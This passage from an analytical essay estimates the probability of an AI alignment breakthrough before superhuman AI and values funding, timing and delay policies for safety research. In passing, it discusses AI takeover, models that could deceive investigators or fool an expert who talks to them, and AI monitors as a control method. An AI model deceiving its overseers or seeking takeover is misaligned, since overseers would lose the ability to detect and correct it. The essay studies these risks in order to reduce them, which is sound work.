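- if AI multiplies labour by only 1.7, as the headcount survey suggests, the chance is 7%.

### The deadline moves too

All these figures keep the deadline at the end of 2031. But the AI systems that could speed up alignment research can also speed up development of more capable AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says this researcher could work on alignment too. OpenAI also says it can't assume progress on alignment and safety will keep pace.

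The table shows the chance of a breakthrough before different deadlines, using a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Deadline | People only | Labour × 1.7 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2031 | 5.2% | 7.0% | 14% | 23% |
| End of 2029 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 11% | 20% |
| End of 2028 | 2.1% | 3.2% | 9% | 18% |
| End of 2027 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 6% | 15% |

If AI multiplies alignment labour by ten but brings the deadline forward to the end of 2028, the chance of a breakthrough still rises from 5.2% to 9%. If it multiplies labour by only 1.7, with the same deadline, the chance falls to 3.2%. The field would do five years of human work in about nine months with tenfold labour, and in three and a half years with 1.7 times the labour. These break-even times are the same for every prior that depends only on total effort, so people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still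 agree on whether AI is helping.

So far AI seems to have brought the deadline only a little closer. Frontier models that OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year on an index of AI capabilities since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate, starting in late 2024, is 14 points a year. If the whole difference were due to AI doing research and the faster rate continued, five years of progress would take about 4.3 years. With labour multiplied by 1.7, the chance of an alignment breakthrough in that time is 6.1%, up slightly from 5.2%.

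Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI's ability to do real research inside companies is growing much more slowly than influential forecasts predict. If Naam is right, the deadline is probably later than those forecasts suggest, but substantial help with alignment will come later too. A forecaster who expects tenfold help and still puts the deadline at the end of 2031 needs to explain why AI would speed up alignment research so much more than the rest of AI research. For example, developers might deliberately slow down or use most of their agents for safety. In a possible sign that priorities are shifting, OpenAI's staff spent 77% more working time on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, and the increase sped up after the Hugging Face attack.

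A forecaster who expects an early deadline and little help from AI with alignment also needs a reason. One reason is that ideas about alignment are hard to check.

The estimate also depends on when the help arrives, and the most capable AI researchers will arrive shortly before the deadline. If the deadline is the end of 2028 and tenfold help comes only in that final year, the chance of a breakthrough is 7%, compared with 9% if the help starts in 2027. A breakthrough in the final year would also leave people very little time to check the idea and use it.

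## What researchers and forecasters say about the chance of success

People who work on alignment know things about the research that the formulas leave out, so their judgement is a separate kind of evidence. But few of them have estimated the chance of a breakthrough, and most of the estimates they do give are of other things.

### Christiano's 10%

Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* gives the most fully explained estimate, which is about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals would require an automatic and efficient way to explain how trained models behave, including models trained on real-world data. ARC would also have to use the explanations to answer questions that nobody can answer by running a model many times and counting the results.

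The plan depends on two unproven assumptions. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation. For example, if a simple search algorithm solves 99% of problems when a mathematician expected 1%, somebody can eventually work out why, and then predict the 99% without running the algorithm. Most mathematicians and physicists believe something like this, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the "no coincidence principle." Christiano thinks it is very likely to hold for neural networks too.

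The second bet is that explaining a pattern isn't much harder than finding it. He thinks this bet will probably fail. Developers find a model's abilities through training, which is an automated search, and ARC hopes to find the explanations with a similar search. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

If "very likely" means 90% and "less than even" means 40%, there is a 36% chance that both bets succeed. An overall chance of 10% then means that, even if both succeed, ARC has about a 28% chance of turning them into working methods in time.

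Christiano uses chess to describe what success would look like. An explanation of a chess program would imply a lower chance of winning in games where the program wasn't trying to win, even though it would never include a statement that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, a developer could estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model can also deceive the investigators, a case that Christiano says will take more philosophical work.

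His estimate is unusually easy to update, because ARC may well find out within 6–12 months if its approach is failing. If half of all failures would show up within a year, a year with no sign of failure should raise his estimate from 10% to 18%.

The 10% estimate also depends on when superhuman AI arrives, and Christiano now expects it sooner. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he changed his mind because of both AI's results in mathematics and computer science and evidence that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. Having less time hurts ARC's chances, but AI that can do mathematics helps them, so it isn't obvious whether the estimate should rise or fall.

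### Do existing methods already fail?

Christiano's other main estimate was a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI. One commenter on his post didn't see how the methods used on today's models could have a 70–80% chance of continuing to work when Christiano had written that those models aren't aligned with human intent.

Christiano replied that he had used "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Today's models misbehave, but he doesn't think they will take over. He also thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

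The commenter still wasn't convinced. He said that most of what people call alignment methods is ordinary reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards, and that recent security incidents had happened at similar rates across models, regardless of how much their developers had invested in alignment. Christiano counts adjusted training environments as an existing method, along with training on documents about good behaviour and using AI monitors, but he thinks these methods are more likely to help than the commenter does.

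Another reader noticed that Christiano's overall chance of an AI takeover is about 20–30%, the same as his chance that the methods break down, even though he thinks a takeover is possible when the methods could have worked. Christiano answered that the match is partly a coincidence. Developers may apply good methods badly, but if the methods fail, they may also find new ones or agree not to build uncontrollable AI. For example, suppose methods break down 25% of the time and half of those cases end in takeover, which contributes 12.5 percentage points. If one in six of the remaining cases ends in takeover because of poor implementation, that adds another 12.5 points, for a total of 25%.

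### People who think a breakthrough is unnecessary

Some researchers think existing methods are basically enough, a view reflected in Adrià Garriga-Alonso's reasons for leaving the field. The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope had already called alignment "basically solved" in Liron Shapira's October 2023 debate *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that training should naturally produce models that grab short-term rewards rather than ones with long-term ambitions that would make them seek power. He expects to see problems coming, because people can already work on supervising superhuman systems.

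David Dalrymple has changed his mind the most. As a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, he looked for ways to get useful work from AI that nobody could trust. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and that the new estimate holds even if alignment research makes no further progress.

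In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, explains why he thinks AI systems' values will probably get better as the systems improve themselves. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had convinced him that an AI could become dangerously good at strategy without learning anything about values. But language models learn from human writing before anybody trains them to pursue goals, and he thinks this teaches them enough about what is good to make that improvement likely.

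His estimate fell from between 70% and 80% in 2022 to below 5% by July 2026, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He lists five ways things could still go badly, and only one is that he is wrong about AI's values. The others include biological weapons, a military first strike and a war between two coalitions of AIs. He also thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power gradually, but he doesn't consider this necessarily bad. Someone who considers that loss of power a catastrophe could agree with all his predictions and still put the probability of catastrophe close to 100%.

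### People who doubt that current plans will work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in 2023 that nobody would solve alignment within a few years. He wanted to stop AI development and hoped that people could make themselves smarter first.

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is less pessimistic. He told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the AI companies' plans could work, but nobody had a strong argument that they would. Like Leike and Hubinger, he expects the problem to change once models pass human level.

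His distrust comes partly from his work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The team had trained it fairly well to answer factual questions without saying racist things. After they trained it on poetry, it still gave inoffensive factual answers but would write horribly racist poems. His new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing several theoretical approaches at once. He thinks even a proof that one of them can't work would be useful, because developers would know to put their effort elsewhere. He expects superintelligence in two to three years but says it could easily take 10–20, which would leave far more time for this kind of work.

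### What the numbers measure

Most published numbers are estimates of *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people mean different things by "doom" and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Even a precise p(doom) wouldn't give the chance of an alignment breakthrough, because AI might not cause a catastrophe even without one.

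*AI Survival Stories* (2026) separates these reasons. AI might never become extremely powerful because of technical barriers, or because people ban the research. If it does become that powerful, it might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do. Here are two forecasters who give the same p(doom), with each chance conditional on the earlier reasons failing:

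| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers stop AI | 10% | 40% |
| A ban stops AI | 10% | 10% |
| AI has acceptable goals | 50% | 25% |
| People detect and disable dangerous AI | 20% | 20% |
| p(doom) | 32% | 32% |

The first is twice as optimistic as the second about AI's goals. Neither has said whether good goals would come from a breakthrough, steady improvement or luck.

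The same number can also refer to opposite outcomes. Christiano gave another estimate of 10% in an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, but it was for the risk that people would try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He said these numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a model. Ten weeks later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%.

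| Person | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 10% | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time |
| Christiano | 20–30% | Existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI |
| Christiano | 15% | Humans lose control of AI within three years |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | AI causes human extinction, with no further progress on alignment |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
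| Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research | 7% | Misalignment causes an existential catastrophe, although governments cooperate and invest heavily in safety |

The last two estimates are from Transformer. Only the first row is about a possible breakthrough, and it covers a single organisation.

### Surveys and forecasting questions

No well-known survey or forecasting question from 2025 or 2026 asks for the chance of an alignment breakthrough before superhuman AI. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risks asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and people who go to such a summit are probably more worried than most.

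The same survey asked people to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% chose technical AI safety research. The others may have doubted that it would succeed, but they may also have thought it already had enough money or that policy work was more neglected.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, most of those asked about alignment considered it harder than other problems in AI. The survey had no question about whether anybody would solve it in time.

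Forecasting platforms have questions about when powerful AI will arrive. On Metaculus, for example, people forecast how long it will take to get from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence. These forecasts can help estimate the deadline for an alignment breakthrough, but not the chance that researchers will meet it.

A good forecasting question about alignment would be hard to write because somebody has to decide whether the event happened before a platform can score the forecasts, and experts might disagree for years about whether a new method worked. A forecaster who predicts failure also can't expect to collect her winnings if the failure is catastrophic. A question about an intermediate result would work better, such as whether ARC will fully explain a particular set of small networks by the end of 2027.

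### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike and Sutskever said they might fail but were optimistic. In the reference case, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of a breakthrough in those four years would have been 4.4%.

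Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. It published early work on training a strong model with a weaker model's answers, the problem that Anthropic later gave to nine copies of Claude. But its main goal, which has a deadline of July 2027, remains unmet. Counting only human work, the same prior gives about a 0.6% chance of a breakthrough in the remaining seven months.

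This is only one case, and a goal isn't a probability, so it is weak evidence of how well experts forecast. But it is a good reason to be careful with estimates that depend on one organisation's plans, because a team can lose its leaders or its computers long before anyone knows whether its ideas work.

### Combining a prior with a judgement

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. To update on new evidence, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a breakthrough were coming than if it weren't.

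| Chance after the evidence, starting from 5% | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 90% | 171 |

Weak evidence is enough to raise the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 5% to about 10%. Respected researchers' optimism would do it if they express optimism in 60% of the cases where a breakthrough is coming and 28% of the cases where it isn't. To justify 50%, they would have to be 19 times as likely to be optimistic when a breakthrough is coming as when it isn't. That is hard to believe, because experts are often optimistic about research that fails.

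A research result can be much stronger evidence than an opinion. Christiano says that explaining AlgZoo, a set of very small networks, would be a huge milestone for ARC. If ARC had an 80% chance of explaining AlgZoo when its approach is going to succeed and a 10% chance when it isn't, doing so would raise ARC's chance of success from 10% to 47%.

Dalrymple's revision also needs strong evidence. Going from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of his two ranges, takes evidence about 12 times more likely if AI is safe than if it isn't. According to *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, this evidence seems to come mostly from thousands of hours of talking to language models. Vendrov says that either Dalrymple is right and technical alignment is basically solved, or the models have fooled somebody who understood the risks very well. We would expect wise answers both from a wise model and from one that is good at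 sounding wise, so for an outsider the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he can't transfer his evidence to other people.

Adding more experts helps only if they know different things. Five independent opinions with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise a 5% prior to 63%. If all five experts have read the same papers and talked to the same models, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than a single opinion, which would raise the prior only to about 10%.

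An expert has usually considered base rates already, so multiplying her odds by the prior odds, as if hers were a likelihood ratio, would count the base rates twice. If her estimate and the prior are about the same event and deserve equal trust, a simple compromise is the geometric mean of their odds. With a prior of 5%, an expert's estimate of 10% gives 7%, and an estimate of 50% gives 19%.

### One programme and the whole field

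The reference case's 5% is the whole field's chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2031, while Christiano's 10% is the chance that ARC, one small organisation, succeeds before superhuman AI. If ARC's success would count as a breakthrough and Christiano is right about its chances, the field's chance of a breakthrough before superhuman AI must be at least 10%. If everyone else together has an independent 5% chance, the total is 14.5%.

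Christiano's estimate for ARC is therefore far higher than the prior. If we divided the 5% equally among the field's 1,900 researchers, a programme with 20 of them would get about 0.05%. Raising that to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. Some programmes are much better than average, and Christiano knows this one extremely well. But people tend to lead the programmes they are most optimistic about, so a leader's estimate is likely to be too high even if researchers as a group are well calibrated.

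Christiano's 10% doesn't carry over to other programmes. Twenty programmes with an independent 10% chance each would give the field an 88% chance of at least one success. Christiano doesn't believe this, since he went back to ARC thinking very few other options were as good. If each of the twenty had a 1% chance, the field's chance would be 18%. If all twenty relied on the same assumption, and it had a 5% chance of being true, the field's chance couldn't be higher than 5%, however many similar programmes people started.

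## How the choice of prior changes the value of a large safety programme

A funder considering a large research programme needs to know what it would add to what will happen anyway. A simple formula for its value is

value = (chance that people need a breakthrough and would use it) × (rise in the chance of getting one before the deadline) × (harm avoided) − cost

A breakthrough is necessary if existing methods would fail and a catastrophe would follow without one. The prior affects only the second term, the rise in the probability of a breakthrough.

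### Why the rise counts

Suppose two forecasters both give a breakthrough a 16% chance by the end of 2031. One uses Laplace's rule with calendar years, and the other uses the log-uniform prior with a limit of 3.5 million researcher-years. They would value a large safety programme differently. The first thinks the chance depends only on how much time passes, so extra researchers would not raise it. The second thinks 10,000 more researcher-years would raise it to 22%.

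A high prior probability of a breakthrough can also leave a safety programme little to add. Someone who is already 99% sure that a breakthrough will come in time can't expect any programme to raise that probability by more than one percentage point.

Cotton-Barratt argues that if a funder doesn't pay for a piece of research, other people will usually do it later, so her money brings the solution forward. For fusion power, he assumes annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion and an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. On these assumptions, an extra dollar of spending is worth about $22.

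Alignment, unlike fusion, has a deadline. Bringing a breakthrough forward from 2045 to 2044 doesn't help if people needed it by 2031. In the reference case, the field will have done 25,900 researcher-years of work by the end of 2031. A programme that adds 10,000 by then would raise the total to 35,900, which the field would otherwise reach in about September 2033. So the programme helps only if the breakthrough would otherwise have arrived in the roughly 20 months after the deadline.

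### Ten thousand more researcher-years

Suppose the programme employs 2,000 people for five years, starting in 2027, at $500,000 per person per year for salaries, computing and overheads. It costs $5 billion and roughly doubles the size of the field at the start. The table shows how much the programme raises the chance of a breakthrough, in percentage points. The last two columns each change one assumption.

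| Prior | Chance by end of 2031, without → with programme | Rise | Rise if crowding exponent is 0.5 | Rise if deadline is end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, researcher-years | 61% → 72% | 10.7 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Log-uniform, up to 3.5 million | 16% → 22% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Semi-informative, 1/100 | 9.6% → 12.5% | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Semi-informative, 1/300 | 5.2% → 6.9% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
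| Semi-informative, 1/1,000 | 2.0% → 2.7% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Semi-informative, 1/3,000 | 0.7% → 1.0% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Laplace, calendar years | 16% → 16% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the priors that count effort, the largest rise is 44 times the smallest. Cotton-Barratt argues that beliefs about difficulty rarely change the value of research by more than a factor of ten or so, because they affect it through a logarithm. This roughly fits the middle of the table, where the log-uniform rise is eight times the rise for 1/1,000. He makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible or can't be solved soon, and someone with those worries might use an estimate like 1/3,000.

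With a crowding exponent of 0.5, the programme has the same effect as about 5,900 uncrowded researcher-years. An exponent of 0 would reduce every rise to zero.

By the end of 2028 the programme would have done 40% of its work, but under the 1/300 prior it would already have produced four-fifths of the rise in the probability of a breakthrough that it could achieve by 2031. This is because the field is smaller in 2028, so each extra researcher-year is a larger percentage of the total. Under Laplace's rule with researcher-years, the rise is larger by 2028 than by 2031, because by 2031 a breakthrough would probably have happened without the programme. These figures assume that the programme can hire 2,000 competent people immediately. If it spent 2027 recruiting, the rise by the end of 2028 under the 1/300 prior would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.3.

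AI could make the programme slightly more useful or almost irrelevant. Suppose AI multiplies all alignment labour by ten, including that of the programme's staff. With a prior of 1/300, the programme then adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of a breakthrough by 2031. But if AI agents do the extra work without needing more people to direct them, 2,000 additional people add only 0.2 points.

### What the programme is worth in money

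To put a monetary value on the rise, we need the other two terms. For the first, Christiano's estimate that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down is a reasonable starting point. Suppose they break down 25% of the time, 80% of those cases would end in catastrophe without a breakthrough, and developers would use a breakthrough half the time. The first term is the product of these figures, 10%, though it could easily be much lower.

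US government agencies commonly value a life at $10 million when they write safety rules, and the economist Charles Jones uses the same figure for AI risk. At that value, the harm from a catastrophe that killed everybody would be $3.4 quadrillion, counting only the 340 million people in the United States.

With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points. This reduction is worth $2.3 trillion, or about 450 times the programme's cost. Each American would pay $15 for a reduction in risk worth about $6,600. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the benefit is over 1,100 times the cost, and even at 1/3,000 it is 166 times the cost.

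The programme breaks even if it raises the chance of a breakthrough by 0.0015 percentage points. A forecaster would expect an increase that small only with a first-trial probability of about 1 in 500,000, and Davidson considers anything below 1 in 3,000 overconfident. The programme is therefore worth its cost under nearly any prior in which effort affects the chance of a breakthrough.

### Best size and rank

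Costing less than $10 million per life saved is an easy standard to meet, though. The charities that GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000, and a philanthropist could give her $5 billion to them instead. A fair comparison should count everyone in the world, so the next table uses 8 billion lives and keeps the 10% chance that people need a breakthrough and would use it. The last column shows how much a funder could spend over the five years before the cost of saving one more expected life through alignment research reached $5,000.

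| Prior | Average cost per expected life saved | Spending at which the next life costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, researcher-years | $60 | $130 billion |
| Log-uniform, up to 3.5 million | $110 | $670 billion |
| Semi-informative, 1/100 | $220 | $210 billion |
| Semi-informative, 1/300 | $380 | $150 billion |
| Semi-informative, 1/1,000 | $940 | $63 billion |
| Semi-informative, 1/3,000 | $2,600 | $17 billion |
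| Laplace, calendar years | No lives saved | 0 |

The best programme size varies by a factor of 40 even among priors that count effort. A funder who trusts the log-uniform prior should expand as fast as she can, although nobody could usefully hire the 270,000 researchers a year that it implies. One who trusts the 1/3,000 prior should stop at a few times the size of the original programme. Laplace's rule gives the original programme its highest value, but justifies a smaller maximum size than the log-uniform prior does because it implies that success will come soon.

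The programme saves a life for less money than the charities in every row but the last. This result depends on the 10% chance that people need a breakthrough and would use it. If that chance is only 1%, every cost in the middle column is ten times as high. Saving a life then costs $3,800 under a prior of 1/300 and $9,400 under 1/1,000, so which use of the money is better depends on the prior. Some catastrophes would also leave many people alive, which would raise these costs further.

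### Compared with one small organisation

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That reduction of 0.4 percentage points is more than twice what the $5 billion programme achieves under the 1/300 prior (0.17 points) and somewhat less than what it achieves under the log-uniform prior (0.56 points).

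His estimate is more cautious than it may look. If we put ARC's 10% chance of success into the formula and assume nobody else could ever achieve the same thing, the risk falls by one percentage point. He claims less than half that reduction, even though he includes some smaller benefits of ARC's work.

If ARC spent $50 million to achieve this, enough for 100 researcher-years at the programme's rates, it would reduce risk about 240 times as much per dollar as the programme does under the 1/300 prior. Even if Christiano overestimates the benefit tenfold, choosing the right project matters about as much as choosing between most of the priors.

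### What could make the programme worthless

Extra effort might have no effect. In Soares's model, every path to a solution takes 30 years, so extra effort wouldn't help meet any deadline within the next few years. A funder who is 90% sure that Soares is right should divide the programme's value by ten. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme would still be worth far more than its cost, but under a prior of 1/1,000 it would do less good per dollar than GiveWell's charities.

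The research might also do harm. One commenter on Jones's work thought that a sudden $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than no money, since many people in AI safety believe that others in the field have increased the risk. The most obvious way research could do this is by making AI more useful, which brings the deadline closer. With the programme, the field reaches 25,900 researcher-years after 3.4 years instead of five, so the programme would cancel its effect on the chance of a breakthrough if it brought the deadline forward by about 19 months. This figure is the same for every prior that depends only on total effort, although a crowding exponent of 0.5 lowers it to about 12 months. An earlier deadline would also leave less time for steady improvement, so the true break-even figure is probably lower.

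The economist Gan models a similar problem for computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the model, a lab moves some computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. A regulator who fixes the split before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the research also advances capabilities.

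Finally, developers might not use the breakthrough, because it might arrive too late, cost too much or fail to convince them. The programme's value is proportional to the chance that they do use it, so a funder may do better by working on adoption directly. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% is worth about three-fifths as much as the whole $5 billion programme, under both the log-uniform and the semi-informative priors. The overall probability of a breakthrough does matter for adoption work, because that work helps only if a breakthrough happens.

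### How much risk does money remove?

The programme looks so cheap because these priors make the first additional researchers very productive. Other economists represent the productivity of safety work differently.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers a single risk of extinction that arrives after about ten years. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, unlimited spending would remove half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

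Jones doesn't claim to know these inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations in which he varied them widely, with risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In 33% of the runs the best level was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. These results leave out future generations, and including even modest concern for them raised the average to 18.4%.

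These results seem too high, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The draft's equations count ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. If we correct this, the optimal spending in the baseline is zero, and the initial risk has to be above about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile. By a rough calculation, some spending would be worthwhile in only about one in six simulations. With a 5% risk, which is closer to AI researchers' survey estimates, the corrected optimum is about 8% of GDP per year.

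Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid a risk of around 1%. That is the value of removing the whole risk, so a funder still needs to know how much of it her money would remove.

Jones's baseline assumes that money buys far less safety than the priors imply. Per dollar, his first spending reduces risk about 3,000 times less than the programme does under the 1/300 prior. On his assumptions, a $5 billion programme would bring Americans benefits of only about $1.9 billion and shouldn't go ahead. He chose the assumptions to illustrate the model and had no data on alignment, but they show that the programme can fail because money buys very little safety, even if it causes no harm and its results are adopted.

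Part of the difference comes from scale. In Jones's model, the hundredth billion dollars is almost as productive as the first, which is a sensible simplification for spending measured in percentages of GDP. Under the priors, returns diminish quickly. If a government spent $310 billion a year on alignment for five years at the same cost per researcher, the chance of a breakthrough under the 1/300 prior would rise by 19.7 points, which is 12 times the programme's effect for 310 times its cost.

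### When to spend the money

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should work on a risk earlier rather than later, because they don't know when they will face it, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on it later. The first table shows the last two effects, since 4,000 researcher-years by the 2028 deadline achieve most of what 10,000 would by 2031.

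However, a funder who saves her money can earn interest on it. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this choice for the philanthropists then funding AI safety. In their model, money buys research and influence over AI developers. Doubling the money spent on research in a year produces only 1.23 times as much growth in research. The chance that AGI goes well then follows an S-shaped curve, so early and late work achieve little, while work in the middle achieves a lot.

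If AGI was likely by 2030, funders should have spent more of their capital each year if the problem was hard (about 35%) than if it was easy (about 25%). If AGI was likely only by 2040, they should have spent less if the problem was hard (8%) than if it was easy (about 18%), because they had time to save up for the steep part of the curve, where extra spending helps most. The priors used for alignment imply only diminishing returns, with no steep part to save for, which favours spending now.

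Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, up from 3% or less. Their results are now mainly of historical interest. More than half of the $32 billion they attributed to the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. They also left out most research by other people, which they considered the model's biggest weakness. Cook admitted sometimes spending only five minutes on an input.

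The best spending schedule usually did only 5–15% better than simply spending the interest. For a funder who can't decide on a prior, choosing the wrong rate may therefore matter much less than the wide range of recommended rates suggests. The size of the budget mattered more, since increasing the assumed $4 billion for AI safety tenfold raised the discounted chance of success from 32% to 67%.

### How long to delay AI

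Governments can also delay superintelligence instead of funding safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines how long people alive today should want to wait before anybody launches it. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people keep dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years.

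In his simplest model, safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If p is the initial risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p × (1/40 + r) / (1/40 − 1/1,400)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is below 1. The table applies this formula to several rates. The first two rows assume that a breakthrough would remove the whole risk and that nothing else reduces it, so the expected risk falls at the rate at which breakthroughs arrive.

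| Rate of safety progress | Risk removed each year | Best delay, initial risk 20% | Best delay, initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs only, 1/300 | 1.1% | None | None |
| Breakthroughs only, log-uniform | 3.5% | None | 6.2 years |
| Moderate steady progress | 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Gan's estimate | 64% | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Extremely fast progress | 99% | 0.8 years | 1.0 year |

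The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait and the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. With an initial risk of 50%, replacing the 1/300 prior with the log-uniform one raises the best delay from zero to six years. A forecaster who cares about future generations should accept longer delays than these, because Bostrom deliberately leaves them out.

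He also thinks a constant rate is unrealistic. Researchers should learn much more once they can study the actual system, so a short pause at that stage could be worth more than a longer one today. In most versions of this model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

The 64% comes from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, in which a month of safety research at a lab's usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan derived the 8.3% from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, since nobody has measured it. It mostly describes steady improvement during a period when AI is already speeding up research, so it is consistent with a low chance of a breakthrough.

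### Learning the arrival rate early

If a life is worth $10 million, nearly every estimate of the arrival rate justifies funding the programme, so learning more about the rate hardly affects the decision. The information becomes valuable when the money has another good use.

Suppose a funder has $5 billion, which could save a million lives through GiveWell's charities. She puts the chance that people need a breakthrough and would use it at 1%, and she thinks first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/3,000 are equally likely. The safety programme would save 2.3 million expected lives in the first case and 200,000 in the second, an average of 1.25 million, so she should fund it. But if she could find out which probability is correct before deciding, she would fund the programme only in the first case and give to the charities in the second, raising the average to 1.65 million lives. At $5,000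 a life, the information is worth about $2 billion, or 40% of her budget.

She would learn little about this by waiting a year to see whether a breakthrough happens, because a year without one is likely in both cases and would lower the probability she gives to 1/100 only from 50% to 49.5%. She needs signs that appear before success does, such as whether a theory's predictions hold for larger networks. Suppose a one-year project gives an encouraging result 80% of the time if the arrival rate is high and 20% of the time if it is low. Knowing that result before committing the money would be worth about $950 million to her, not counting the value of whatever the project discovers.

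Gan estimates the value of similar information for a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 5% without delaying AI by more than a year. If the regulator knows only that safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan estimates, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years when the regulator meets both limits. If the regulator knows that the estimate is right, the loss falls to 4.1%. If productivity could be below 57% of the estimate, no policy can guarantee that both limits are met.

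A funder can get some of this benefit by paying in stages. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) gives the example of a US government programme for small businesses that by default pays for a feasibility phase first and funds development only for projects that pass it. Biotechnology companies also often finance their partnerships in stages. The alignment programme could start with many small teams that rely on different assumptions, then expand those whose early predictions come true. The first stage would produce research as well as information, so it should usually be better than waiting. In the reference case, starting the programme a year late would save 20% of the cost but lose 17% of the rise under 1/300.

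Bostrom recommends the same flexibility for launching superintelligence. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a policy of launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

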